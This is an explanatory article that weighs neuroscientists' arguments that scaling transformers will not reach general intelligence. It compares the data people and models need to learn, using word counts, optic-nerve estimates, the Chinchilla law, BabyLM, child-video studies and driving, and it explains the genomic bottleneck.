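# Neuroscience-based objections to scaling-only AI: what critics say current systems lack

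## What is the objection to AI built by scaling alone?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), training data and computing power without changing the basic method. Much of the progress in language models since about 2020 has come this way. Many neuroscientists and cognitive scientists doubt that scaling alone can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. They argue that brains have mechanisms that today's models lack, and that a larger model of the same kind will lack them too.

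The objection comes in several versions, and some could be right even if others are wrong. Knowing how companies build these systems helps in judging any version.

### How developers build a frontier model

Nearly all frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a fixed stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the network draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

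*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers start with random parameters, also called weights. They repeatedly run text through the network, which assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, then score the predictions and adjust the weights to make the true sequence more probable. The score, called the loss, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A correct token with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 contributes 3 bits. A loss of 3 bits is equivalent to a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The network picks up whatever regularities help lower the loss, without anyone programming in grammar or chemistry.

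A pretrained model continues text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers next reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as code or mathematical proofs, and training reinforces what worked. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what models know still comes from pretraining. Microsoft AI (2026) followed this order with its MAI-Thinking-1 model and designed the reinforcement learning for "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that performance improves by about the same amount each time the training is multiplied by a given factor.

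After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can still adapt to its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but nothing from the conversation is stored in the weights when it ends.

### The case for scaling

Defenders of scaling argue that when developers multiply the parameters, data and computing power by some factor, the loss falls by a predictable amount, and that it falls again if they repeat the increase. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes gains so consistent from one generation to the next that they became known as scaling laws. *LLM progress*, an online essay, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. This means that if multiplying the resources by ten produces one step of improvement,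 two steps take a hundred times the resources and three take a thousand. Scaling is therefore expensive, but its defenders consider it dependable because it doesn't require new ideas.

Another argument is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but hardly at all during a single project, so researchers improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. That helps until a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes it. Sutton's second conclusion is more awkward for anyone who wants to copy the brain. Because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, he argued, designers should build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, instead of the ideas themselves.

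Sutton's argument counts against some of the neuroscientists' proposals but not others. He warned against the kind of design that wires in a concept of objects because infants seem to have one. But copying the brain's way of storing memories offers a general method, and the history he describes is no reason to reject it as long as it improves with more computation.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most recent version of the case for scaling in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the many techniques around a modern model are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published the essay with the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for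 the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported a fit of two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. However, the figures cover only one company's models and one kind of text, and better prediction of code is little evidence of whether a robot can load a dishwasher.

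### The objection from neuroscience

The most complete recent statement of the objection is *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous, Sejnowski and colleagues, 2026). It draws its argument from discussions at a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and programme managers. In the paper, "NeuroAI" means research that uses findings about brains to improve AI, and AI to study brains.

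The critics object that nearly all the money goes to one design, and that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps in what that design can do. They concede that frontier models improve rapidly, solve open problems in mathematics and are impressively robust within language, and that scaling may well continue to produce gains.

One gap is physical interaction. AI can pass the bar exam, but Zador and colleagues say no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They attribute this to the demands of acting in the world, which takes continuous control in real time, with noisy and partial senses and no way to reset after a mistake. A model trained on collected text and video does not learn under those conditions, because people chose the data and the model's actions can't change it. Animals' brains evolved together with their bodies, and one influential theory holds that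 animals learn by predicting the effects of their own actions.

The gap in learning comes largely from the fixed weights. A medical image classifier trained at one hospital performs worse at another with different scanners and cannot correct itself, whereas a doctor improves with every patient. Brains learn at many speeds at once. One system stores single episodes quickly, another extracts regularities over months and years, and chemical signals such as dopamine help set when and how much to learn. While developers start models from random weights, brains start with useful wiring from evolution. They also have layers of control to fall back on. The reflex that steadies a person's gaze when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to play a part. When new glasses throw it off, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days.

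Finally, current models are inefficient. They need far more data than a child and far more energy than a brain. Zador and colleagues blame hardware that separates memory from processing, and networks that do dense computation at every step regardless of the input.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* is a position paper and, in part, an appeal for funding for its authors' field. It describes no experiment in which one of these mechanisms closed a gap that scaling had left open. Much of its reasoning starts from something brains do and models don't, and concludes that this difference is why models fail. That conclusion needs separate evidence for each mechanism. The paper acknowledges some weaknesses, including that the direct evidence for predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain predicts its input and passes on only the errors, is still contested. It also argues from history, tracing perceptrons,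 convolutional networks and attention to specific findings in neuroscience. That history is a good reason to keep looking to neuroscience for ideas, but it hardly shows that the next important one must come from there.

### Four different claims

"AI needs what brains have" can mean at least four things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

The boldest objection is that no system can be generally intelligent without some particular brain mechanism. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a longer report of the same workshop under the same title, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents. Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses the world and acts on it. One of their reasons is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. That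 is weak support, since every agreed example is also made of living cells.

A system that lacked the mechanism but matched people on all tasks, including unfamiliar ones, would refute the claim that the mechanism is necessary. A critic could reply that the system has only "simulated" general intelligence, which Fellous and colleagues say language models may already show. But if no performance could count as real general intelligence, the claim is no longer about what systems can do. A critic could also reply that the system developed the mechanism during training. In that case, the neuroscientists would be right that intelligence requires the mechanism but wrong that engineers have to design it in.

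A second claim is that the need exists only in certain domains, above all robotics. Much of what Zador and colleagues say about bodies requires only this weaker claim. No level of AI skill at proofs or programming could refute it, so AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't affect it. A robot that learned from a great deal of data by ordinary methods and then coped in unfamiliar kitchens would be strong evidence against it.

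Some critics claim only that brain mechanisms are more efficient. They think present methods could reach the same abilities, but would need much more data and energy. Testing this means comparing how much data and energy systems of equal skill used. The claim would be weaker if brain-inspired designs kept failing to match transformers given the same resources, or if conventional models closed the gap on their own. What to count is disputed, because people begin life with whatever evolution gave them. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that people may just be better at learning things that are relevant in the human world, rather than at learning in general.

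The remaining claim is that present methods will plateau and the field will then need ideas from the brain. Zador and colleagues want alternatives ready "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". This is prudent research policy, but the prediction is almost impossible to refute, because progress this year is consistent with a plateau the year after. The claim that the plateau has already arrived can be tested. It was popular in late 2024, when headlines announced that scaling was dead, and many people took the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as confirmation, according to Transformer. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are strong evidence against it. If a plateau does come, the way past it could lie in neuroscience, in a quite different branch of AI, or in designs that AI systems find for themselves.

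### What counts as "scaling-only"

Almost no frontier developer now only scales pretraining. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers have added: reinforcement learning, chains of thought (intermediate reasoning written out before the answer), agents that use tools, and retrieval of external documents. Critics who said that text prediction would never be enough can claim that the industry now agrees with them, while defenders can reply that this is still scaling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the defenders' argument in December 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Clark granted that larger models were bringing smaller improvements on hard benchmarks, but argued that scaling was continuing if one also counted the computing power that a model uses after training.

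Measurements of progress give something to both sides. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024: over the next two years the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast as over the two years before. The shift roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, and likewise points to reasoning models. Something besides bigger pretraining seems to have mattered, then, as the critics had said in general terms it would. But what mattered was a method that AI researchers had used for decades, and it too improves with more computation. (Who gets the credit is murkier still. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described one reinforcement learning algorithm in the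 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it.)

Zador and colleagues call retrieval, tools and long context windows "workarounds for an architectural gap". Retrieving a document doesn't change what the model will know tomorrow, and a context window, however long, empties between sessions. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about action, calling what language-model agents do "pseudo-actions" because the same network predicts the input and generates the actions, with no separate controller. These are real differences from brains, but they don't show that the systems are limited in what they can achieve, because workarounds can be effective. People with poor memories, for example, can accomplish a lot by using notebooks.

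The most workable definition of scaling is enlarging a method rather than changing it. Introducing RLVR was a change of method, while spending ten times as much on it is scaling. By this definition, the objection in late 2026 has to address the whole system, which is a transformer trained by pretraining and reinforcement learning, with tools, external memory, and weights that stay fixed in use. The distinction also makes OpenAI's loss curve harder to interpret. If gains follow the logarithm of resources, a sevenfold steepening means that the logarithm of resources began to grow seven times as fast, that the methods improved, or some of both. The curve alone cannot show which, so it is better evidence against a plateau than it is for scaling as the cause.

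### Who the critics are, and how many researchers agree

The critics agree on little beyond the doubt itself. Transformer describes the positions of LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Cao.

- Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, blames the architecture, and wants models that predict the effects of actions in an abstract form instead of predicting raw words or pixels.
- David Silver, formerly of DeepMind and once Sutton's student, objects to the source of the learning. He wants systems that learn from their own trial and error, with no human data to imitate.
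- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is back to needing research.
- Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, doubts that a model with fixed weights can produce truly new ideas, and would join it to explicit symbolic concepts.
- Rao and colleagues would keep transformers as components and add separate networks for action, a structure that builds complex wholes from parts, and a memory for particular events.
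- Zador and colleagues have the widest programme, which extends to robot bodies and new kinds of chip.
- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as people do, and presses for better ways to measure what it does.

LeCun, Silver and Cao have all founded companies on the alternatives they favour, much as OpenAI has built its business on scaling, so both camps have a commercial stake in the debate. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, takes a middle position. He says existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

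The figure that critics cite most often for opinion in the wider field comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a verdict on language models, though the question covered every current approach. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer (slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on embodiment), so the 76% may not be a share of all 475.

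Doubt about scaling also doesn't amount to support for neuroscience. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, the older tradition in AI. Of those who answered on embodiment, 75% agreed it is important for the future of AI research, but the report's chapter on embodiment calls a body a sufficient basis for learning cause and effect and "not strictly necessary". The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so its respondents had seen only the early results of RLVR and none of the 2026 results in mathematics.

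## How much more data do AI models need than people?

People seem to be more sample-efficient than AI models, meaning they need far less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Critics of scaling often treat this gap as their best evidence that the brain has a better way of learning. Estimates of the gap range from a millionfold to none, depending mainly on whether one counts only words or also what a child sees, hears and touches.

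### Counting words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the usual comparison in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words over 18 years, or some 100,000 waking hours. Patel estimates that a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold. Developers of leading open models have reported training on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so the person's 200 million words equal about 260 million tokens, and the largest of those training sets is about 150,000 times that size.

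Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to build models that learn more like people, estimates that people are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than AI models. It has raised $180 million, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Core Automation, the other company in the article, aims to cut the data a model needs by a factor of 100.

Comparing how much data people and models need measures sample efficiency only if both end up with the same skills, and they don't. A frontier model is trained on more case law, chemistry papers and computer code, in dozens of languages, than anyone has read, and no adult could answer questions across all of it. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore go toward breadth that people never acquire. But a child of five speaks fluently after hearing perhaps 50 million words, and breadth can't explain why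 a model needs more than that to learn grammar.

### Counting the senses

Children also get data that isn't words. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun argued that a small child has already received more data through the optic nerves than a language model gets from text. He multiplied 2 million nerve fibres (both eyes together) by 10 bytes per second each and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in the first four years, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so by this estimate the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data.

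Some of these inputs are too high. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured how much information cells in guinea-pig retinas send in response to natural scenes, and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through about a million fibres. That is 10 bits per second per fibre, whereas LeCun assumed 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% instead of doubling the total. The table extends both versions of the estimate to age 12.

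| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for the second eye | 2 | 1.2 |
| Bits per second | 160 million | 12 million |
| Waking seconds to age 12 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Total | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |

Text corpora have also grown, and 40 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each make 80 terabytes. By the corrected estimate, a child still takes in about 4 times as much data. Much of any text is predictable, so each token carries only about 4 bits of information, and counting only that information raises the factor to 15. But this second figure removes the redundancy from the text while leaving most of it in the visual data.

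The comparison depends on how redundant visual input is. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The corrected optic-nerve figure, at 4 bits per token, is 600 trillion by age 12, which is thousands of times more. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls the raw bitrate meaningless, because a person looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits a second about a scene that hardly changes. He notes that estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel's estimate fits this fairly well, since 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, or roughly one simple image.

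Even on Patel's count, including sensory input narrows the gap. A person's total would be between a hundred and a few thousand times smaller than 40 trillion training tokens, instead of 150,000 times smaller.

Patel, Gwern and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, also object that people born blind, or even deafblind, are about as intelligent as everyone else outside tasks that need the missing sense. If visual data were what made people capable, lacking it should be devastating. This is a good argument against using terabytes of visual data to explain human learning, but a weaker one against sensory experience in general, because a deafblind child still touches, moves, and handles objects while someone teaches them words. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he says the calculation is controversial. Another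 rough estimate is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child still takes in more than a text corpus contains.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. The lower word count is doubtful, since sign languages are languages too and signers convey ideas about as fast as speakers do.

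### Would a larger network need less data?

Bigger models learn more from each token, and the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter (nobody knows whether it is), people may learn from little data simply because their networks are large, and further scaling might let AI learn from less data too.

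A well-known scaling law makes it possible to check. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the law's predictions.

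The saving from an infinitely large model follows in four steps.

1. Training costs about 6ND operations. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, the point at which moving a little of the budget from data to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses.
2. At that point the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two together equal (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
3. Let N grow without limit, and the size penalty vanishes. To end up with the same loss on a smaller amount of data D′, the data penalty alone must equal the old sum: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β.
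4. Solving for the ratio gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the constants from 2022 (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), the ratio is 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the software used to estimate those constants had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their own fit to 240 data points recovered from a graph in the original paper has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which makes the ratio 7.1. Patel, who makes the same argument, puts the ratio at about 10.

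The saving is small because the penalties for limited model size and limited data are about equal to begin with. Removing the size penalty lets the data penalty double without making the model worse overall, and the data penalty doubles when the data shrinks by a factor of about 7. An infinitely large Chinchilla would still need about 200 billion tokens, several hundred times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. A model only 20 times larger than the best size for its budget, matching Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters, would need about a quarter of the data.

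The calculation assumes a model with the best balance of size and data for its training compute, which many models don't have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens using about 80 times less data on the 2022 constants, or 170 times less on the refit. The preference for small models therefore explains part of the apparent need for data, but not most of the 100,000-fold gap.

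A more serious problem is that the formula has to be extrapolated far beyond the models it was fitted to. A person has several hundred thousand synapses for every token of language, whereas nearly all the fitted models had fewer parameters than training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter from their main fit. The formula described these runs badly, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute budgets. The formula is therefore least reliable at low ratios of tokens to parameters, where the brain would fall, and the limited evidence suggests that ordinary training does worse there than the formula predicts.

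Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, going through the text ten times. Extra parameters helped up to a point, after which the loss on the training text kept falling while scores on several tests levelled off or dropped, a sign that the models were memorising. The best size depended on the test, and scores on tests of knowledge about concepts kept improving up to larger model sizes than scores on grammar tests did.

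All of this concerns transformers trained to predict the next token by gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the error). The derivation is strong evidence that enlarging such models won't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that size matters a lot under some other training method. Gwern suggests that enormous networks, trained with very large steps on small and varied datasets, might learn to generalise as people do. He presents this as speculation, and testing it would take models with trillions of parameters. Byrnes thinks the idea that the brain is a gigantic language model is coherent but wrong, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

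A model that matches a person's loss also doesn't necessarily match their ability. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, seems to predict the next token better than people can, but people outperform it at almost everything else. The skills people learn efficiently probably don't include next-token prediction, so people may have no meaningful place on the Chinchilla curve.

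### Training on a child's share of language

The most direct test is to train a model on roughly as much language as a child hears. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its organisers calculate that Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

Many of the results come from BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the strongest models from several years of this research. The best reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million,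 while individual people score close to 90%.

The gap is wider for harder grammar. A model with the GPT-2 design, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on a set of constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples. On forming questions, such models scored barely above chance and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. By about age five, after around 50 million words, children handle syntax much as adults do. The models also had the advantage of being able to go through their text up to ten times. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still take more data than humans get. They add that this doesn't prove that children are born with rules of grammar.

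Oddly, training the models on speech to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference. Children presumably get something from being spoken to that these models can't get from a transcript.

The competition has not shown rapid progress. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 of a baseline that used the previous year's winning design. In the 10-million-word track, the winner narrowly beat the baselines, 58.3 to 57.3. Neither using more computing power nor presenting easy text first, the most popular idea among entrants, reliably helped in either track. The successful methods changed the training objective or the architecture.

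In September 2026 an AI system that runs research projects on its own held the top score on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this system, Qiushi Engine, reviewed the literature, invented training methods, tested them and built on the results. Its best model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best model from any other team. The scale differs from the one used in 2025, so these scores can't be compared with that year's. On questions about everyday physical actions, guessing would score 37.5, and the leading models scored between 36 and 41.

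A model trained on only as many words as a child encounters learns a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about how objects behave. That is roughly what one would expect if children learn about objects by looking at and handling them. Adding images to the training data has not solved the problem so far. No entry in the 2024 competition beat the baselines for combined text and images, and the only text-and-image entry in 2025 scored below them. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied may be partly to blame. The models are also small academic ones, some of which train in minutes, so the results are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve under the same limits.

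### Learning words from one child's video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment, which used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one boy's head. The recordings span ages 6 to 25 months and cover about 1% of the time he was awake. The researchers trained two networks together, one for images and one for transcribed speech. Training made the internal codes for a video frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they hadn't. The model had no built-in assumption that words refer to objects.

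The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures and checked which picture it chose. For 22 concepts from the child's own footage, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That was not far below the score of CLIP, a similar type of model trained on 400 million captioned images. When the pictures were unfamiliar and showed objects on plain backgrounds, the accuracy of the model trained on the child's footage fell to about 35%. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise in meaningful ways with less input than they get.

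The experiment supports him for a few dozen concrete nouns, since general-purpose learning linked those words to things using a tiny fraction of one child's experience. But choosing among four pictures requires much less than a toddler's command of words, and the experiment didn't test verbs, grammar or conversation.

Vong and Lake later extended the study to all three children in the same collection of recordings in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data. The result held for each child and for several network designs. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that such models train too differently from how children learn to support any conclusion about children. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), a model trained on the video only once, in chronological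 order, still learned which words went with which objects, which answers part of his objection.

Other projects have moved to larger collections. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started from 478 hours of recordings and kept 138 for training, partly by using another AI model to discard clips in which the words didn't match the picture, a filter children don't have. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) offers a benchmark and baseline models trained on 863 hours from BabyView, which combines recordings from 31 children and so no longer represents any one child's experience. The BabyVLM Challenge, a competition for models that combine vision and language at this scale, starts at NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* in 2026.

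### Learning to drive

Outside language, critics cite driving most often. Patel observes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as training data, he says, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

The figures partly support Patel's claim. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with the company's supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Tesla's total is over 3,000 times larger, as Patel says, but Waymo's is only about 70 times larger, unless we include the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation. Miles driven are also not the same as miles of training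 data. And companies collect much of this experience to handle rare dangers, which a teenager with 20 hours of practice doesn't handle well either.

Defenders of current methods reply that the 20 or 30 hours teenagers spend learning to drive leave out their years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. They also point out that a car's computer can only hold a model much smaller than a brain. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is about 1/3,000 of the number of synapses in a brain. By the logic of the Chinchilla law, a model of limited size needs much more data to perform as well as a larger one. Nobody has shown that driving follows that law with similar constants, but smaller driving models plausibly do need more data.

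Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours with billions of miles is unfair. In the fairer comparison he proposes, a general learning algorithm that exists today would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

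He also rejects the reply that such a model would be too big for a car. Onboard memory limits what a company can sell, but a laboratory could run a much larger model in a data centre and let it practise in a simulator, so that limit doesn't explain why no one has demonstrated such a model. Still, the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than a failed attempt. Simulating eighteen years of experience for a very large model would be expensive, and a company that wants working robotaxis has little reason to pay for it when it can collect more miles.

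### The data needed for one more skill

All these totals combine the data needed to train a model from nothing with the data needed to teach a trained model something new. One could excuse the first by saying that pretraining has to make up for what evolution gave people. Patel argues that this excuse fails for the second, since a pretrained model has supposedly caught up, yet teaching it new skills still takes a lot of data. AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice.

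Patel's evidence is mostly job advertisements for experts and the billions of dollars in yearly revenue at the firms that supply their work. It shows that companies find the data worth buying, but it doesn't show how little data a model needs. Buyers want a model that performs a task reliably in thousands of variations for millions of customers, and they'll keep paying for examples as long as those bring in more than they cost.

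Models appear to need far less data when they learn from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A frontier model can read the documentation of an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly, or pick up an invented notation from one example. By this measure, its sample efficiency is close to a person's and sometimes better. But the skill doesn't outlast the session. Making it permanent normally requires more training, and training is the stage at which models use far more data than people.

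A model's quick learning from prompts also depends on its slow learning during training. Charpentier and colleagues report that the BabyLM organisers looked into testing models with prompts alone, instead of training them further for each task, but dropped the idea because models trained on so little text didn't learn robustly in context. They cite earlier research in which the attention circuits needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least ten times the language a person meets by adulthood. A fairer test of the gap would give an educated person and a pretrained model the same textbook and exercises, let the model update its weights, and compare what each could still do a month later without the book.

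### Could a better algorithm close the gap?

Byrnes believes that there are far better learning algorithms than today's and that the brain runs one of them. He guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need only about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and less on how few examples the brain needs to learn. He has not published an algorithm that would achieve this.

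Most known ways of saving data require extra computation. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal amount of fresh text, but it takes just as much computation. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns to write new documents related to those in its corpus, and developers then add these to the training data. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought, but generating the documents took extra computation. In one of the exceptions, a transformer first trained on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns from simple simulated grids then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

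Text has been easy to get, so developers had little reason to push such methods hard, and there may be easy gains left. Flapping Airplanes expects to need more than those gains and, The Decoder reports, is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. The published savings are still small compared with the gap between models and people. If improvement follows the logarithm of the amount of data, 60% of the benefit of a twentyfold increase in text equals the benefit of about six times as much text. Even Patel's generous count of sensory data leaves people at least a hundred times more data-efficient than models.

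## What does the brain start with before it learns?

People may need less data than AI models because they don't start from nothing. A prior is the structure or knowledge that a learner brings to a task, which favours some hypotheses over others before the learner sees any evidence. With a strong and accurate prior, a few examples can be enough. Developers begin pretraining with random weights, whereas hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have shaped a newborn's brain. Many neuroscientists think this explains much of the gap in data needs, but they disagree about what a child inherits.

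### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

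The genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the human brain, as a short calculation shows.

1. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses.
3. Recording where one synapse leads means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹. That takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.
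4. The full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The real shortfall is larger, because the list leaves out how strong each connection is and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Only very small nervous systems have few enough connections for the genome to list them all. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between them needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

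A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres find their targets by chemical markers on other cells, and the same local circuit can repeat many times across the cortex.

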